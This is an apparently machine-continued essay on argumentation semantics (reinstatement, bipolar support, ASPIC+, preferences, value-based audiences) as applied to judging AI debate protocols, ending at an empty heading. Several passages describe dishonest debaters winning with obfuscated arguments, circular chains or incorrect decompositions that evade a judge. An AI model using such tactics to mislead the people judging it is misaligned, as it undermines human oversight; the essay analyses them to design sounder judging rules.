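An argument is defeated if an undefeated argument attacks it. A game position is a win for the player about to move if they can move to a position that is not a win for the other player. These are the same rule apart from the names and the direction of the arrows, but Ludäscher and Xia knew of no earlier work that discussed them together. Argumentation researchers had studied the first version, while database theorists had studied the second. The rules also match on graphs with cycles, where players can sometimes avoid losing by repeating moves for ever. These draws correspond to the arguments that grounded semantics leaves undecided.

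To guarantee the correct verdict, only the side that should win has to play perfectly. In the Bali debate, the proponent can answer B1 with C1 and B2 with C3, and win whatever the opponent does. The opponent can win only if the proponent makes a mistake, which can happen only in reply to B2, because B1 has just one reply and it is a good one. Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the proponent plays C2 and the opponent doesn't think of the weather records, the proponent still wins, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that either side played well.

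The game also shows which parts of the tree explain the verdict. *On the Structure of Game Provenance and its Applications* (Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, 2024) traces the reasons for a position's value by following the moves that could determine it and leaving out blunders, such as a move from a winning position to one the other player can win. For R, this leaves both objections and the replies C1 and C3. C2 and D1 drop out because answering B2 with C2 is a blunder. Half the claims in the debate as played therefore have no bearing on whether R is in.

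Despite this danger, there is a strong reason to play a single line. If every claim has ten possible attacks and each line has ten replies, the tree has more than ten billion arguments, while the judge of one line reads eleven. Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For any such problem, a fast judge can reach the right answer from a reasonably short debate if both debaters play perfectly. One of their examples is counting the primes in a range. The debaters keep halving the range, as they did with the list of eight numbers, until they disagree about a single number. For a range of a billion numbers this takes about thirty rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime.

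Several things can break the agreement between the last-unrefuted rule and the labels:

- The side that ought to win chooses a bad attack when a good one is available, as the proponent did with C2.
- A good attack exists, but the side that needs it can't find it.
- The debate stops before the side that ought to win can give a good answer.
- The judge treats an irrelevant reply as a refutation, such as a remark about Bali's beaches in answer to the passport problem.
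- The debaters repeat earlier claims, which can create a cycle and a line with no end.

Better training might fix carelessness, but a flaw that is too hard to find is a deeper problem, because perfect play can require far more computing power than any debater has. Obfuscated arguments are troublesome for this reason, and recent protocols try to reward honesty without assuming unlimited search. According to Li and colleagues, prover-estimator debate does so only with average-case guarantees and under a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier work used. Their own protocol gives worst-case guarantees and a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other side does. Like prover-estimator debate, it covers only problems that are sufficiently stable, which roughly means that tiny errors along the way don't change the answer.

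### The verdict depends on what is in the tree

The bottom-up procedure works no better than the last-unrefuted rule when both are applied only to the transcript. The claims R, B2, C2 and D1 form a chain, and the two methods always agree on a chain, so the opponent wins under either. Adding C3 changes the result.

Small changes to the full tree show which arguments the verdict depends on. Removing either C1 or C3 puts one of the objections to R in, so the opponent wins. Removing D1 puts C2 in, but R stays in. A new claim that nobody answers reverses the verdict if it attacks R, C1 or C3, but not if it attacks any of the other four arguments. An opponent with time for one more piece of research should therefore look into the showers or the passport office rather than the dates of the rainy season.

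Someone who wants a fair verdict should do the same. Once the graph is a tree, choosing carefully between grounded and preferred semantics cannot make up for a missing reply or a mistaken arrow, and in a real debate most branches are missing.

### The dispute over reinstatement

Both rules rely on reinstatement. If B attacks A and C refutes B, both treat A as if nobody had attacked it. The philosopher John Horty argued against this in *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001). (Defeasible reasoning uses rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly".) Horty's targets included a logic designed by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. Prakken sets out the counterexamples and replies to them in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* (2002).

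The first example has three arguments about a creature called Tweety: it flies because it is a bird, it does not fly because it is a penguin, and it flies because it is a magic penguin. More specific reasons defeat more general ones, so the magic penguin argument defeats the penguin argument. This reinstates the bird argument, even though being a bird isn't why Tweety flies.

One might accept this, since Tweety does fly, but Horty also gives an example in which the conclusion is wrong. Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in department X have at least half a million. For a new employee in department X, the most specific rule defeats the one about new employees, which reinstates the rule about employees in general. We then conclude that this person is a millionaire, although nothing we know about new employees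 supports that.

Prakken agrees that the conclusion is wrong but attributes the error to how the example represents what we know. Readers take for granted that new employees are not typical employees, so the general rule does not apply to them. If we add this assumption as an argument E, E attacks the claim that the person is a millionaire. The fact about department X does not refute E, because a new employee there is still new. So the claim is out even with reinstatement, and we can conclude only that the person has at least half a million.

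Horty's third example is about Larry, a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood. The example assumes that lawyers are rich but public defenders are not, and that people who live in Brentwood are rich but people who rent there are not. Each reason for thinking Larry rich loses to a more specific reason, so Horty concludes that he is not rich. Dung's semantics do not reach this conclusion, because each argument that Larry is rich also attacks the argument from the other pair that he is not, so every argument has an attacker. Horty suggests evaluating arguments while constructing them and discarding hopeless ones at once. Prakken answers that calling an argument hopeless at that stage assumes that a later refutation of its attacker would not save it, which rejects reinstatement in advance. Prakken again adds the unstated exceptions, one for public defenders and one for tenants. With these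 exceptions, both arguments that Larry is rich are out, and it follows that he is not rich.

In other cases with the same structure, reinstatement seems right. Suppose John says that the suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, who is more credible, says that the suspect did not kill the victim, and Al, who is more credible still, says that the suspect did. Al's testimony removes the only reason to doubt John. In another of Prakken's examples, the sentence for theft can be up to six years in prison, for theft out of poverty it can be no more than three, and for theft during a riot it must be more than four. Each rule takes priority over the one before. Prakken finds a sentence of between four and six years reasonable for a poor person who steals during a riot, which means that the six-year limit from the general rule applies again.

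Prakken's reply is persuasive about these examples, but it makes reinstatement very hard to refute, since one can always answer a counterexample by adding a missing argument. Prakken warns against adjusting the representation just to get the desired answer. The reply needs general principles about when one reason cancels another and when it merely outweighs it. For statistics about groups, a good principle is that information about a subclass overrides conflicting information about the larger class. The principles for moral reasons and witnesses are less clear. Intuition alone will not settle the matter either. Prakken remarks that too much formalism corrupts logicians' intuitions, while ordinary people may not understand the pattern, and teaching it to them would spoil the test. Researchers have since run experiments on reinstatement.

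Choosing a different semantics does not avoid the problem on a tree. *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)* (2025) lists several semantics that violate reinstatement, including one called CF2. The proof uses a cycle in which a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a. These semantics allow {a} as an extension, without c, although a defends c by attacking b. But when there is no cycle, CF2 gives the same result as Dung's four semantics, so under CF2 too the new employee would count as a millionaire if E were missing.

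Horty's objection also applies only to direct reinstatement, where all three arguments conflict over their final conclusions. Horty does not object when C undermines a step inside B, for instance by pointing out that someone identified Tweety as a penguin during a blizzard. The reply about expedited passports also undermines a step, because it removes the reason for thinking the passport will be late.

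Where the objection does apply, the opponent has to know which attack to make. Suppose the proponent's root claim is that the new employee in department X is a millionaire. If the opponent says that new employees have less than half a million, the proponent can cite department X, and the opponent has no reply to that. But the proponent cannot answer if the opponent says instead that new employees are not typical employees.

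## Claims that rest on several subclaims

The graphs so far contain only attacks, but debaters also give reasons for their own claims. Under the 2019 rules, each debater backs a claim with two to four subclaims. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about counting primes:

1. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20. The honest debater objects that there are 8.
2. The next round is about the primes up to 10. The dishonest debater counts 5 and the honest debater counts 4.
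3. The last round is about the primes between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater counts 2 and the honest debater counts 1.

The judge now has only a handful of numbers to look at, and 7 is the only prime among them.

The dishonest debater is the proponent here. To get from 5 to 9, the proponent must be counting 4 primes from 11 to 20, which is correct. The claims in the first two rounds are then:

- R, the root claim: there are 9 primes up to 20.
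- L: there are 5 primes up to 10.
- U: there are 4 primes from 11 to 20.
- O: there are only 4 primes up to 10, namely 2, 3, 5 and 7.

If we record only that O attacks L, grounded semantics marks O in and L out. It also marks R in, because nothing attacks R. The proponent wins with a false total despite losing one of the two counts that support it.

We could fix this by adding an attack from O to R, but the same fix would be wrong in other debates. Suppose the proponent says that the traveller should go to Bali because it is warm and cheap, and the opponent shows that it is expensive. The warmth is still a reason to go. In both debates, one of the root claim's two supporting claims has been refuted, but the claim about the prime count needs both, while the claim about Bali may need only one.

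Even when a claim needs all its subclaims, a debater can lose one and so lose the argument, though the claim may still be true. For example, a debater might say that there are 8 primes up to 20 because there are 5 up to 10 and 3 from 11 to 20. Both counts are wrong, but the errors cancel and the total is right. This debater should lose under the 2019 rules as soon as the debate turns to either count, but should win in the protocol of Kenton and colleagues, because the judge assesses only the final answer.

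### Three readings of support

Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex added support arrows to Dung's graphs, alongside the attack arrows. A *bipolar argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments, a set of attacks and a set of supports, where each support is an ordered pair of arguments. One way to evaluate such a graph is to translate the supports into extra attacks and then apply an ordinary semantics. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) points out that the choice of extra attacks depends on what "support" means.

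Researchers mostly use three readings, which *Collective Argumentation* (2021) sets side by side. Suppose that x supports y.

- *Deductive support*, from Guido Boella and colleagues, means that anyone who accepts x must also accept y. If y falls, x falls too, so whatever attacks y also attacks x. And if y attacks some z, then x attacks z as well.
- *Necessary support*, from Farid Nouioua and Vincent Risch, means that nobody can accept y without accepting x. Whatever attacks x therefore also attacks y. And if x attacks some z, then y attacks z as well.
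- *Evidential support*, from Nir Oren and Timothy Norman, starts from *prima facie* arguments, which need no backing. Every other argument must trace its support back to one of these. An attack on x brings down y only if it cuts y's last link to the evidence, so no fixed rule says which pairs of arguments get an extra attack. A debater can also answer an attacker by cutting off the attacker's own support, as *Abstract argumentation and answer set programming* (2022) explains.

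We can apply all three to the prime debate. Suppose that L and U are prima facie, that each supports R by a separate arrow, and that nobody answers the opponent's objections.

| The opponent refutes | Deductive | Necessary | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| L only | R stands | R falls | R stands |
| L and U | R stands | R falls | R falls |
| R itself | R, L and U fall | only R falls | only R falls |

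The deductive column looks strange because R survives the loss of every reason for it. Deductive support means that if L is accepted, R must be too, but it doesn't require R to have any support. It also describes this debate poorly, since accepting that there are 5 primes up to 10 doesn't by itself commit anyone to there being 9 up to 20. The necessary reading gives the right verdict on the prime count, and the evidential reading does so on the two reasons for visiting Bali.

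*Cyclic Supports in Recursive Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) notes that reversing every support arrow turns a framework with necessary support into an equivalent one with deductive support, and vice versa. A judge who mistakes the direction of the arrows will therefore misinterpret the supports without noticing. The paper also shows that adding supports to a framework of attacks does not increase the computational complexity of the standard questions about acceptance.

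### "All of these" and "any of these"

A single claim can have both kinds of backing. The proponent might defend the total of 9 by adding two counts and, independently, by citing a published table. A diagram cannot express this if each subclaim has its own arrow and every arrow is interpreted the same way, but several richer formalisms can.

Søren Nielsen and Simon Parsons let a set of arguments attack together. A *joint attack* succeeds only if every member of the set is in, so a claim is in when each set that attacks it has at least one member that is out. Polberg (2016), in *Understanding the Abstract Dialectical Framework*, gives the example of a prosecution that needs means, motive, opportunity and evidence to prove guilt. In the prime debate, O and U jointly attack R, because 4 and 4 make 8, but neither attacks it alone. The opponent can thus use the proponent's correct count to refute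 the total, not just the argument for it.

Joint attacks can also express support if we add an argument that each subclaim fails. Let L′ be "the count L fails", which only L attacks, and let U′ be the corresponding argument for U. If L′ and U′ attack R separately, R needs both L and U. If they attack R only as a pair, either L or U is enough.

Gerhard Brewka and Stefan Woltran took a more direct route. In an *abstract dialectical framework*, each claim has its own *acceptance condition*, a logical formula that says when to accept it given the status of the claims it depends on. An attack becomes "not", a set of jointly needed subclaims becomes "and", and independent reasons become "or". For the prime debate we need some further claims:

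- J: the two ranges up to 20 include every number exactly once.
- L₁: there are 3 primes up to 5.
- L₂: there are 2 primes above 5 and up to 10.
- J₁: the two ranges up to 10 include every number exactly once.
- Q: 7 is the only prime above 5 and up to 10.

The acceptance conditions are

R: L ∧ U ∧ J

L: L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ J₁

L₂: ¬Q

and we accept U, J, L₁, J₁ and Q outright. Since Q holds, L₂ fails, so L fails and R fails with it. The four correct claims on the proponent's side make no difference. If the condition for R were L ∨ U, as for independent reasons, R would survive on the strength of U. With a published table T as a second line of defence, the condition becomes (L ∧ U ∧ J) ∨ T, and the opponent has to refute the table as well.

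Attacks alone are enough if each node of the graph is a whole chain of reasoning instead of a single claim. ASPIC+, a framework developed by Henry Prakken, Sanjay Modgil and others, takes this approach. The argument for R contains the arguments for L and U as parts, and an attack on any part counts as an attack on the whole. Independent reasons are separate arguments with the same conclusion, so refuting one does not refute the others. ASPIC+ also uses preferences among premises and rules to decide which attacks succeed. The drawback of using whole chains as nodes is that the number of arguments grows quickly. A claim with three subclaims, each with three possible defences, has 27 arguments.

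Some simple debates don't need this much structure. Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, define an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion. A set of arguments supports a further argument when the set's sentences include all of that argument's premises. They prove that a strict version of their semantics reduces to ordinary deductive support if every argument has exactly one premise, no two arguments share a premise, and nobody disputes that the conclusions follow. A debate under the 2019 rules doesn't meet the first condition from the start, because each debater offers at least two subclaims.

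### Attacking the step

An opponent may also accept every subclaim but deny that together they establish the claim. For this reason, the 2019 rules allow objections to the overall structure of an argument. Barnes and colleagues report that in the physics debates, dishonest debaters often broke a problem down incorrectly and then made claims that were individually true but led to a wrong answer.

In the prime debate, for example, the honest debater uses cross-examination to ask what "between 5 and 10" means, and the dishonest debater answers that it means above 5 and up to 10, which makes the count of 2 false. If the range included 5, the count would be true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the proponent would have counted 5 twice, and the honest debater could attack the addition. In the acceptance conditions, the first definition makes L₂ false and the second makes J₁ false. The proponent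 loses L either way, but the opponent has to know which definition applies before choosing what to attack.

ASPIC+ distinguishes attacks on a premise, on a conclusion and on the inference between them. Attacking the inference is called *undercutting*, and it is possible only when the inference allows exceptions. Addition allows no exceptions, so here the opponent would have to attack the premise that no number appears twice. Müller and colleagues give each argument a name, which is itself a sentence claiming that the conclusion follows from the premises. A debater can undercut the argument by attacking that sentence like any other.

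Attacking the support arrow itself is riskier. The recursive frameworks of Alfano and colleagues permit such attacks, but under the necessary reading, a support from L to R means that R requires L. Defeating the support removes that requirement, so an opponent who attacked the step this way would help the proponent. Writing the step out as a further subclaim, as J does, avoids the problem.

### When the parts look right and the total is wrong

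Deductive support from a set of claims can leave a debate with no grounded verdict. Suppose the judge accepts O, that there are only 4 primes up to 10, and nobody has yet attacked L₁ or L₂. If we take the addition for granted, L₁ and L₂ jointly support L. A complete extension would have to contain O, L₁ and L₂, since nothing attacks them. It would then also have to contain L, which O attacks. So there is no complete extension, and therefore no grounded one. *Splitting Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks and Supports* (Berthold, Blümel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complicated example of the same failure.

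Preferred semantics still gives an answer. There are two preferred extensions, one containing O and L₁ and the other containing O and L₂. This seems to fairly describe what the judge knows, which is that one of the two counts must be wrong. With a hundred subclaims there would be a hundred preferred extensions, each leaving out a different subclaim.

The same reasoning applies to obfuscated arguments. *Debate update* warns that the fatal error in such an argument is very hard to find. If the judge has an independent reason to accept O, preferred semantics rejects L even if nobody finds the error, whereas under the 2019 rules the argument would stand.

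Berthold and colleagues focus mainly on evaluating a framework piece by piece, as the 2019 rules do for a large dispute. When the graph includes supports, their method finds only some of the preferred and grounded extensions. The example above suggests why working in pieces is difficult. A judge who considered L₁ and L₂ on their own would accept both, and would discover only at the next level up that they are incompatible.

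One way to restore a verdict is to relax the demand that people accept whatever their claims support. The weaker semantics of Müller and colleagues lets someone accept all the premises of an argument and still reject the argument if they cannot defend it against an attack. In their example, a newspaper quotes Clara as saying that Anne-Sophie owns a certain violin, while Diego says that Hilary owns it. A reader can accept that Clara said this without deciding who owns the violin. This rule is sensible for testimony, but in the prime debate it would let the judge accept that there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 more up to 10, and still accept a total of 4. The stricter version requires an explicit reason to doubt the inference, which suits arithmetic better.

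Berthold, Blümel and Rapberger (2025), in *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation*, consider a similar relaxation for a formalism in which people use rules to reason from assumptions that others can attack. They combine it with a stricter definition of defence, under which an assumption cannot help defend itself. The combination keeps all the properties they wanted, including that at least one extension always exists.

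Müller and colleagues also allow a person to reject an argument that nobody has attacked. For example, someone who hears that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so might doubt that Alex said it, without having a counterargument. Complete semantics does not permit this, since it requires people to accept every unattacked argument. The last-unrefuted rule doesn't permit it either, though the human judges in the 2019 debates could presumably doubt a conceded subclaim.

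### Circular support

Suppose a debater says that 100 + 100 = 150 because 2 × 100 = 150, and that 2 × 100 = 150 because 100 + 100 = 150. Accepting either claim gives the other the support it needs. A judge can therefore accept both if the rules require only that each claim has its support and that nothing attacks it.

Most frameworks with support have some way to prevent two claims from being accepted only because they support each other. Under the evidential reading, the two claims fail because neither traces back to a prima facie argument. In the framework with necessities that Polberg describes, the accepted arguments must fit an order in which the first needs no support and each later one gets the support it needs from those before it. Two claims that each need the other can't be ordered this way. Alfano and colleagues count every argument in a circle of supports as defeated, along with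 any argument that needs one of them. They compare the circle to a logic program whose only rule is "a if a", which gives no reason to conclude a.

Excluding items that require each other is the right result for reasons, but not for every kind of dependence. Alfano and colleagues give the example of a restaurant menu on which white wine requires fish. If fish also requires white wine, their definition excludes both from every menu, although a diner could order them together. Before applying the definition to a debate, one has to check that an arrow means "this is why we should believe it" and not just "these go together".

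Whether circular claims are defeated or undecided also affects the claims they attack. Under the grounded semantics for abstract dialectical frameworks, two claims remain undecided if each is accepted exactly when the other is. If one of them attacks a third claim, that claim may remain undecided too. Treating the circular claims as defeated cancels the attack, so a debater cannot use circular reasoning to block an opponent's claim.

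AI debate researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. Debaters might avoid ending their arguments in facts the judge can check, either by arguing in a circle too long to fit in the transcript or by giving a chain of reasons that never ends. One reply is that the judge sees the whole path from the root claim down, so an opponent can point out a short circle. In a system where each person sees only one subquestion, a repeated question might go unnoticed.

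The reply to a long circle is different, and it depends on how the judge treats the last claims in a debate. When no rounds are left, a judge who reads "X because Y and Z" should accept X only if Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident. Otherwise the judge should stay unsure, and that uncertainty carries back up to the root. This is in effect the evidential reading, where the prima facie arguments are the claims the judge can check unaided. The last-unrefuted rule instead treats any unanswered claim as prima facie, so if the debate stops partway round the circle, the debater who made the last claim wins.

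Making debaters accept a penalty to choose where the debate goes next, as in the arrangement Barnes described to Filan, could also help, because a debater who steers the debate in a circle never recovers the penalty. If neither side accepts the penalty, the judge has two competing answers and no good reason to trust either, so an honest debater who lacks a short argument may get only a draw.

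## Deciding which attacks succeed

The labelling procedure treats every arrow in the graph as a refutation, so an unanswered objection makes its target *out*, however weak the objection. In a real debate, someone first has to decide whether the objection is strong enough to count. Argumentation theorists therefore distinguish an *attack*, which records that two arguments conflict, from a *defeat*, which is an attack that succeeds. The usual rule is that x defeats y if x attacks y and y is not stronger than x. The semantics then treat defeats as the attacks in an ordinary framework.

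Under this rule, two equally strong arguments that attack each other also defeat each other. But in the fact-checking system of Han and colleagues, a tie produces no attack, so the system can accept two pieces of evidence that contradict each other.

### Premises, conclusions and inference steps

*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) illustrates the three kinds of attack in ASPIC+ with an example. We believe that John was in Holland Park one morning, and therefore in London. Jan then tells us that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time.

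- If we simply assumed that John was in the park, Jan's testimony attacks a premise. ASPIC+ calls this *undermining*.
- If we concluded that John was in the park because we saw him there while jogging, the testimony attacks a conclusion, which is *rebutting*.
- We then learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan is his friend. This does not show that John wasn't in Amsterdam. It attacks the step from "Jan says so" to "it is so", which is *undercutting*.

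In ASPIC+, undercutting attacks always succeed, while undermining and rebutting attacks normally fail if the target is stronger. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, by Modgil and Prakken (2018), explains why. When two arguments reach opposite conclusions, there are reasons on both sides to weigh. An undercutter gives no reason for the opposite conclusion. In an example from the philosopher John Pollock, we infer that an object is red because it looks red, but then notice a red light shining on it. The light is a reason not to draw the inference, but it is not evidence that the object is some other colour. Ranking the original argument above the undercutter would amount to drawing the inference anyway.

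When someone assumes a premise only because there is no evidence against it, an argument to the contrary also defeats that premise without any comparison of strength.

Undercutting is attractive to a debater with a weak case because the judge cannot dismiss "Jan has a reason to lie" as less convincing than Jan's testimony. Someone has to attack the undercutter, perhaps by showing that Jan and John have never met, and strength does matter for that attack.

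### When the weaker argument attacks

Suppose a attacks b, b does not attack a, and the judge rates b as stronger, which we write b ≻ a. *Preference in Abstract Argumentation* (Kaci, van der Torre and Villata) compares four ways of turning attacks and preferences into defeats. In the table, Att(x, y) means that x attacks y.

| Method | x defeats y when | Result on this graph |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the attack | Att(x, y) and not y ≻ x | No defeats, so a and b are both accepted |
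| Reverse it | the "drop" condition holds, or Att(y, x), not Att(x, y) and x ≻ y | b defeats a, so b is accepted |
| Keep it | the "drop" condition holds, or Att(x, y) and not Att(y, x) | a defeats b, so a is accepted |
| Have each attack the other | any of the conditions above holds | a and b defeat each other |

In the last case, {a} and {b} are rival preferred extensions, as in the standoff over Nixon's pacifism. Dropping the attack is the most common method, according to *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022), and ASPIC+ uses it.

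The four methods differ only over one-way attacks. If a and b attacked each other, all four would keep only the attack from the stronger argument. In the three-argument Bali graph, for instance, the courier's claim of two weeks and the passport office's claim of eight weeks attack each other. If the judge finds the courier more credible, all four methods decide in favour of Bali.

If b is the root claim, the proponent wins when we drop or reverse the attack and loses when we keep it. Reversing the attack also puts a out, so a can't defeat other claims, which it could still do if we dropped the attack.

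Accepting both arguments is a fault when they contradict each other. In *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Amgoud and Vesic imagine someone who wants to buy a violin. An expert says it is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive. The buyer's three-year-old son says it is not a Stradivarius. The child's statement attacks the expert's argument, but the expert's conclusion, that the violin is expensive, does not attack the child's statement. The expert is more reliable, so we drop the child's attack. Nothing then defeats either argument, so the buyer accepts both and believes that the violin is and is not a Stradivarius.

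Reversing the attack gives the right answer here, and Amgoud and Vesic later proposed doing so. But Kaci and colleagues describe a case with the same graph in which reversal gives the wrong answer. A parent forbids a child to watch television on a weekday evening because the child has classes. The child says the classes have been cancelled. Even if the parent's arguments generally carry more weight, the parent can't use a ban based on the classes to refute the child's statement that they are cancelled, and needs a new argument.

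The two cases have the same graph and ranking but need different verdicts, so no rule that uses only the graph and the ranking can get both right. Modgil and Prakken draw a similar lesson and would repair the violin example by including the expert's intermediate claim, that the violin is a Stradivarius, as a separate argument. This claim and the child's statement attack each other, and the expert's claim is stronger, so the child loses without any reversal.

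Whether an attack succeeds also depends on whether the judge compares the attacking argument with the whole argument it opposes or only with the part it attacks. Suppose an argument uses a travel forum's estimate that passports take two weeks to conclude that a traveller's passport will arrive in time, and therefore that the traveller can board a flight. The passport office says eight weeks. The judge trusts the office more than the forum, but is even surer that a traveller with a passport can board. If the judge compares the office's estimate with the whole argument, and ranks that argument by its last step, the attack fails. The judge then accepts that the traveller can board while rejecting the claim that the passport will arrive in time. Modgil and Prakken avoid this by comparing the attacking argument only with the part it attacks, in this case the forum's estimate.

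Their repair assumes that the graph includes every possible argument, and they say that we cannot expect perfect results from a reasoner who leaves some out. Debate transcripts nearly always omit some. If the expert's intermediate claim is missing, one safeguard is to forbid any extension from containing two arguments when one attacks the other, even if the attack fails. Modgil and Prakken recommend this definition of conflict-freeness. It rules out the contradiction about the violin but does not produce a winner, because nothing defeats either argument and a complete extension would therefore have to contain both, which this definition forbids.

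Kaci and colleagues also tested the four methods against six formal principles. Under grounded and complete semantics, only keeping the attack met both of these conditions: it never accepts two arguments when one attacks the other, and adding a preference never removes an argument that every extension contained. All the attacks in a debate tree are one-way, however, so this method would ignore everything the judge said about strength, even though the two conditions seem ideal for a judge who answers questions one at a time.

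### Audiences with different values

Some disagreements are about values rather than about which argument is better supported. One person says income tax should go up to promote equality, and another says it should not because enterprise deserves its reward. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, points out that each may accept the other's argument as sound and still keep their own position. Accepting both arguments is reasonable here, unlike in the violin example, because a person can think that enterprise deserves reward but not at the expense of equality. The two policies still conflict, so someone has to rank the values.

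A *value-based argumentation framework* adds three things to a set of arguments and attacks: a set of values, a function val that gives each argument the value it promotes, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. For a given audience,

x defeats y when Att(x, y) and not val(y) ≻ val(x).

This is the method of dropping attacks, except that values are ranked instead of individual arguments. An audience that puts equality first accepts the case for raising the tax, and one that puts enterprise first accepts the case against it.

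Some arguments win with every audience. Suppose a₁ attacks a₂, a₂ attacks b, and b attacks a₁, where a₁ and a₂ promote one value and b promotes another. If the audience prefers b's value, the attack from a₂ fails and b is in. If it prefers the other value, b's attack on a₁ fails, so a₁ defeats a₂ and b is still in. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon argues that persuasion should be possible on such arguments even when people disagree about values.

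In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give factual arguments the value "truth" and require every audience to rank it highest, which prevents wishful thinking. In a debate about where to go on holiday, for example, a preference should not decide whether a passport will arrive in time. Other arguments in the debate do depend on preferences, so whoever runs it has to tell the judge whose ranking of the other values to use. Otherwise, a judge who likes warm weather would apply that preference to a traveller who may not share it.

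### Arguing about strength

The debaters may also dispute the ranking. Modgil and Bench-Capon's *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* gives an example in a dialogue about the weather. One speaker says it will be dry because the BBC forecasts sunshine, and the other says it will be wet because CNN forecasts rain. The first replies that the BBC is more trustworthy, and the second responds that CNN has the better statistical record.

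Each of the last two statements ranks one forecast above the other. In Modgil, *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, such claims are arguments like any other, except that they attack an attack. "The BBC is more trustworthy" attacks the CNN forecast's attack on the BBC forecast. Two arguments that support opposite preferences must also attack each other, and a further argument about preferences can decide between them. If someone adds that statistics are a better guide than instincts about trustworthiness, and nobody answers, the claim about CNN's record prevails. The BBC forecast then no longer defeats the CNN forecast, and we should expect rain.

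In an AI debate, this puts the grounds for the judge's comparison into the transcript, where an opponent can challenge them. But the debaters could argue about strength indefinitely, so at some point the judge has to accept a comparison that nobody has defended.

Dunne, Modgil and Bench-Capon show in *Computation in Extended Argumentation Frameworks* that a computer can still find the grounded extension quickly when the extra arrows are added. But a preferred extension no longer has to contain everything in the grounded one, so grounded semantics is not always the more cautious choice.

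### Scoring a chain of reasoning

An argument with several steps needs an overall strength before the judge can compare it with another. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) names two principles as among the most popular in ASPIC+. In their usual form, they work as follows:

- *Weakest link*: an argument is weaker than another if its least certain premise is weaker than all of the other's premises, and its least certain step is weaker than all of the other's steps. Only uncertain premises and steps count.
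- *Last link*: the comparison covers only the last uncertain step of each argument. Premises matter only if neither argument has an uncertain step.

Modgil and Prakken apply both principles to a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring is misbehaviour, and the library may exclude people who misbehave, but it may not exclude professors. Suppose the rule for excluding people who misbehave is the strongest of the three, followed by the rule protecting professors, and then the claim that snoring is misbehaviour. Suppose also that we are less sure that this person snores than that this person is a professor. By last link, we compare only the two rules about exclusion, so the professor has to leave. By weakest link, the doubts about snoring make the whole argument for exclusion weaker than the argument against it, so the professor stays.

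They then give an example about whisky with the same structure. Someone was born in Scotland, so they are Scottish, so they like whisky. But the same person loves fitness, so they do not like whisky. Here it seems right for doubts about the early steps to weaken the conclusion, as they do under weakest link. Modgil and Prakken report the view that last link suits legal and other normative rules, while weakest link suits reasoning about facts.

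Most questions in AI debate research are factual, which favours the weakest-link principle, but this principle ignores the length of a chain. If a chain has ten independent steps that are each 90 percent reliable, all ten hold only about 35 percent of the time, yet weakest link ranks the chain equal to a single 90 percent reliable step. A debater could therefore add steps as weak as the weakest one without lowering the chain's rank. Numerical strength scores can take length into account, but they replace the labels "in" and "out" with a scale.

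### What to ask the judge

There are two simple ways to ask the judge about an attack. One is a comparison, such as "Which is better supported, this claim or the objection to it?" The other is a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this objection refute the claim?" Under the 2019 rules, the judge decides whether a claim is better with or without an objection, which is close to answering a yes-or-no question.

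Comparing how well two claims are supported works when they contradict each other, such as the passport office's eight weeks and the courier's two. It works badly when a reply misses the point. "Bali has nice beaches" is better supported than "the passport will be late", but doesn't rebut it. A comparison also makes no sense for an undercutter, because the judge has to decide whether the objection gives a reason to distrust the inference. It therefore seems best to ask first whether the objection would undermine the claim if true, and to ask for a comparison only if the two make competing claims about the same thing.

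In either case, the judge should ignore any replies to the objection, because the semantics will account for them later. A judge who marks an objection as weak because someone has already refuted it counts the refutation twice, and the objection will stay weak even if the refutation turns out to be wrong.

A judge's comparisons can form an inconsistent ranking, whereas yes-or-no answers cannot, because they settle each attack separately. Suppose Alaska, Bali and Hawaii are rival answers that all attack one another, and the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii. Without the comparisons, there are three preferred extensions, one for each destination. With them, an attack succeeds only if the judge prefers the attacking destination to the one it attacks, and the three successful attacks form a cycle. The only preferred extension is then empty, so no destination is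 accepted, and there is no stable extension.

If the judge tossed a coin for each of the three comparisons, the answers would form a circle in two of the eight possible patterns. A consistent ranking prevents this, because the weakest argument in a circle cannot defeat a stronger one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use this fact to prove that, if no circle of attacks involves just one value, an audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is not empty. The proof requires the ranking of values to be transitive.

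Treating a circular set of comparisons as a tie is more honest than asking the judge to rank all the rival answers, which may force an arbitrary choice on a judge who has no settled view. The tie restores the mutual attacks and therefore the three preferred extensions. In a debate tree, no three claims all attack one another, so the judge can give circular answers about distant claims without affecting the verdict.

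### How one wrong judgment spreads

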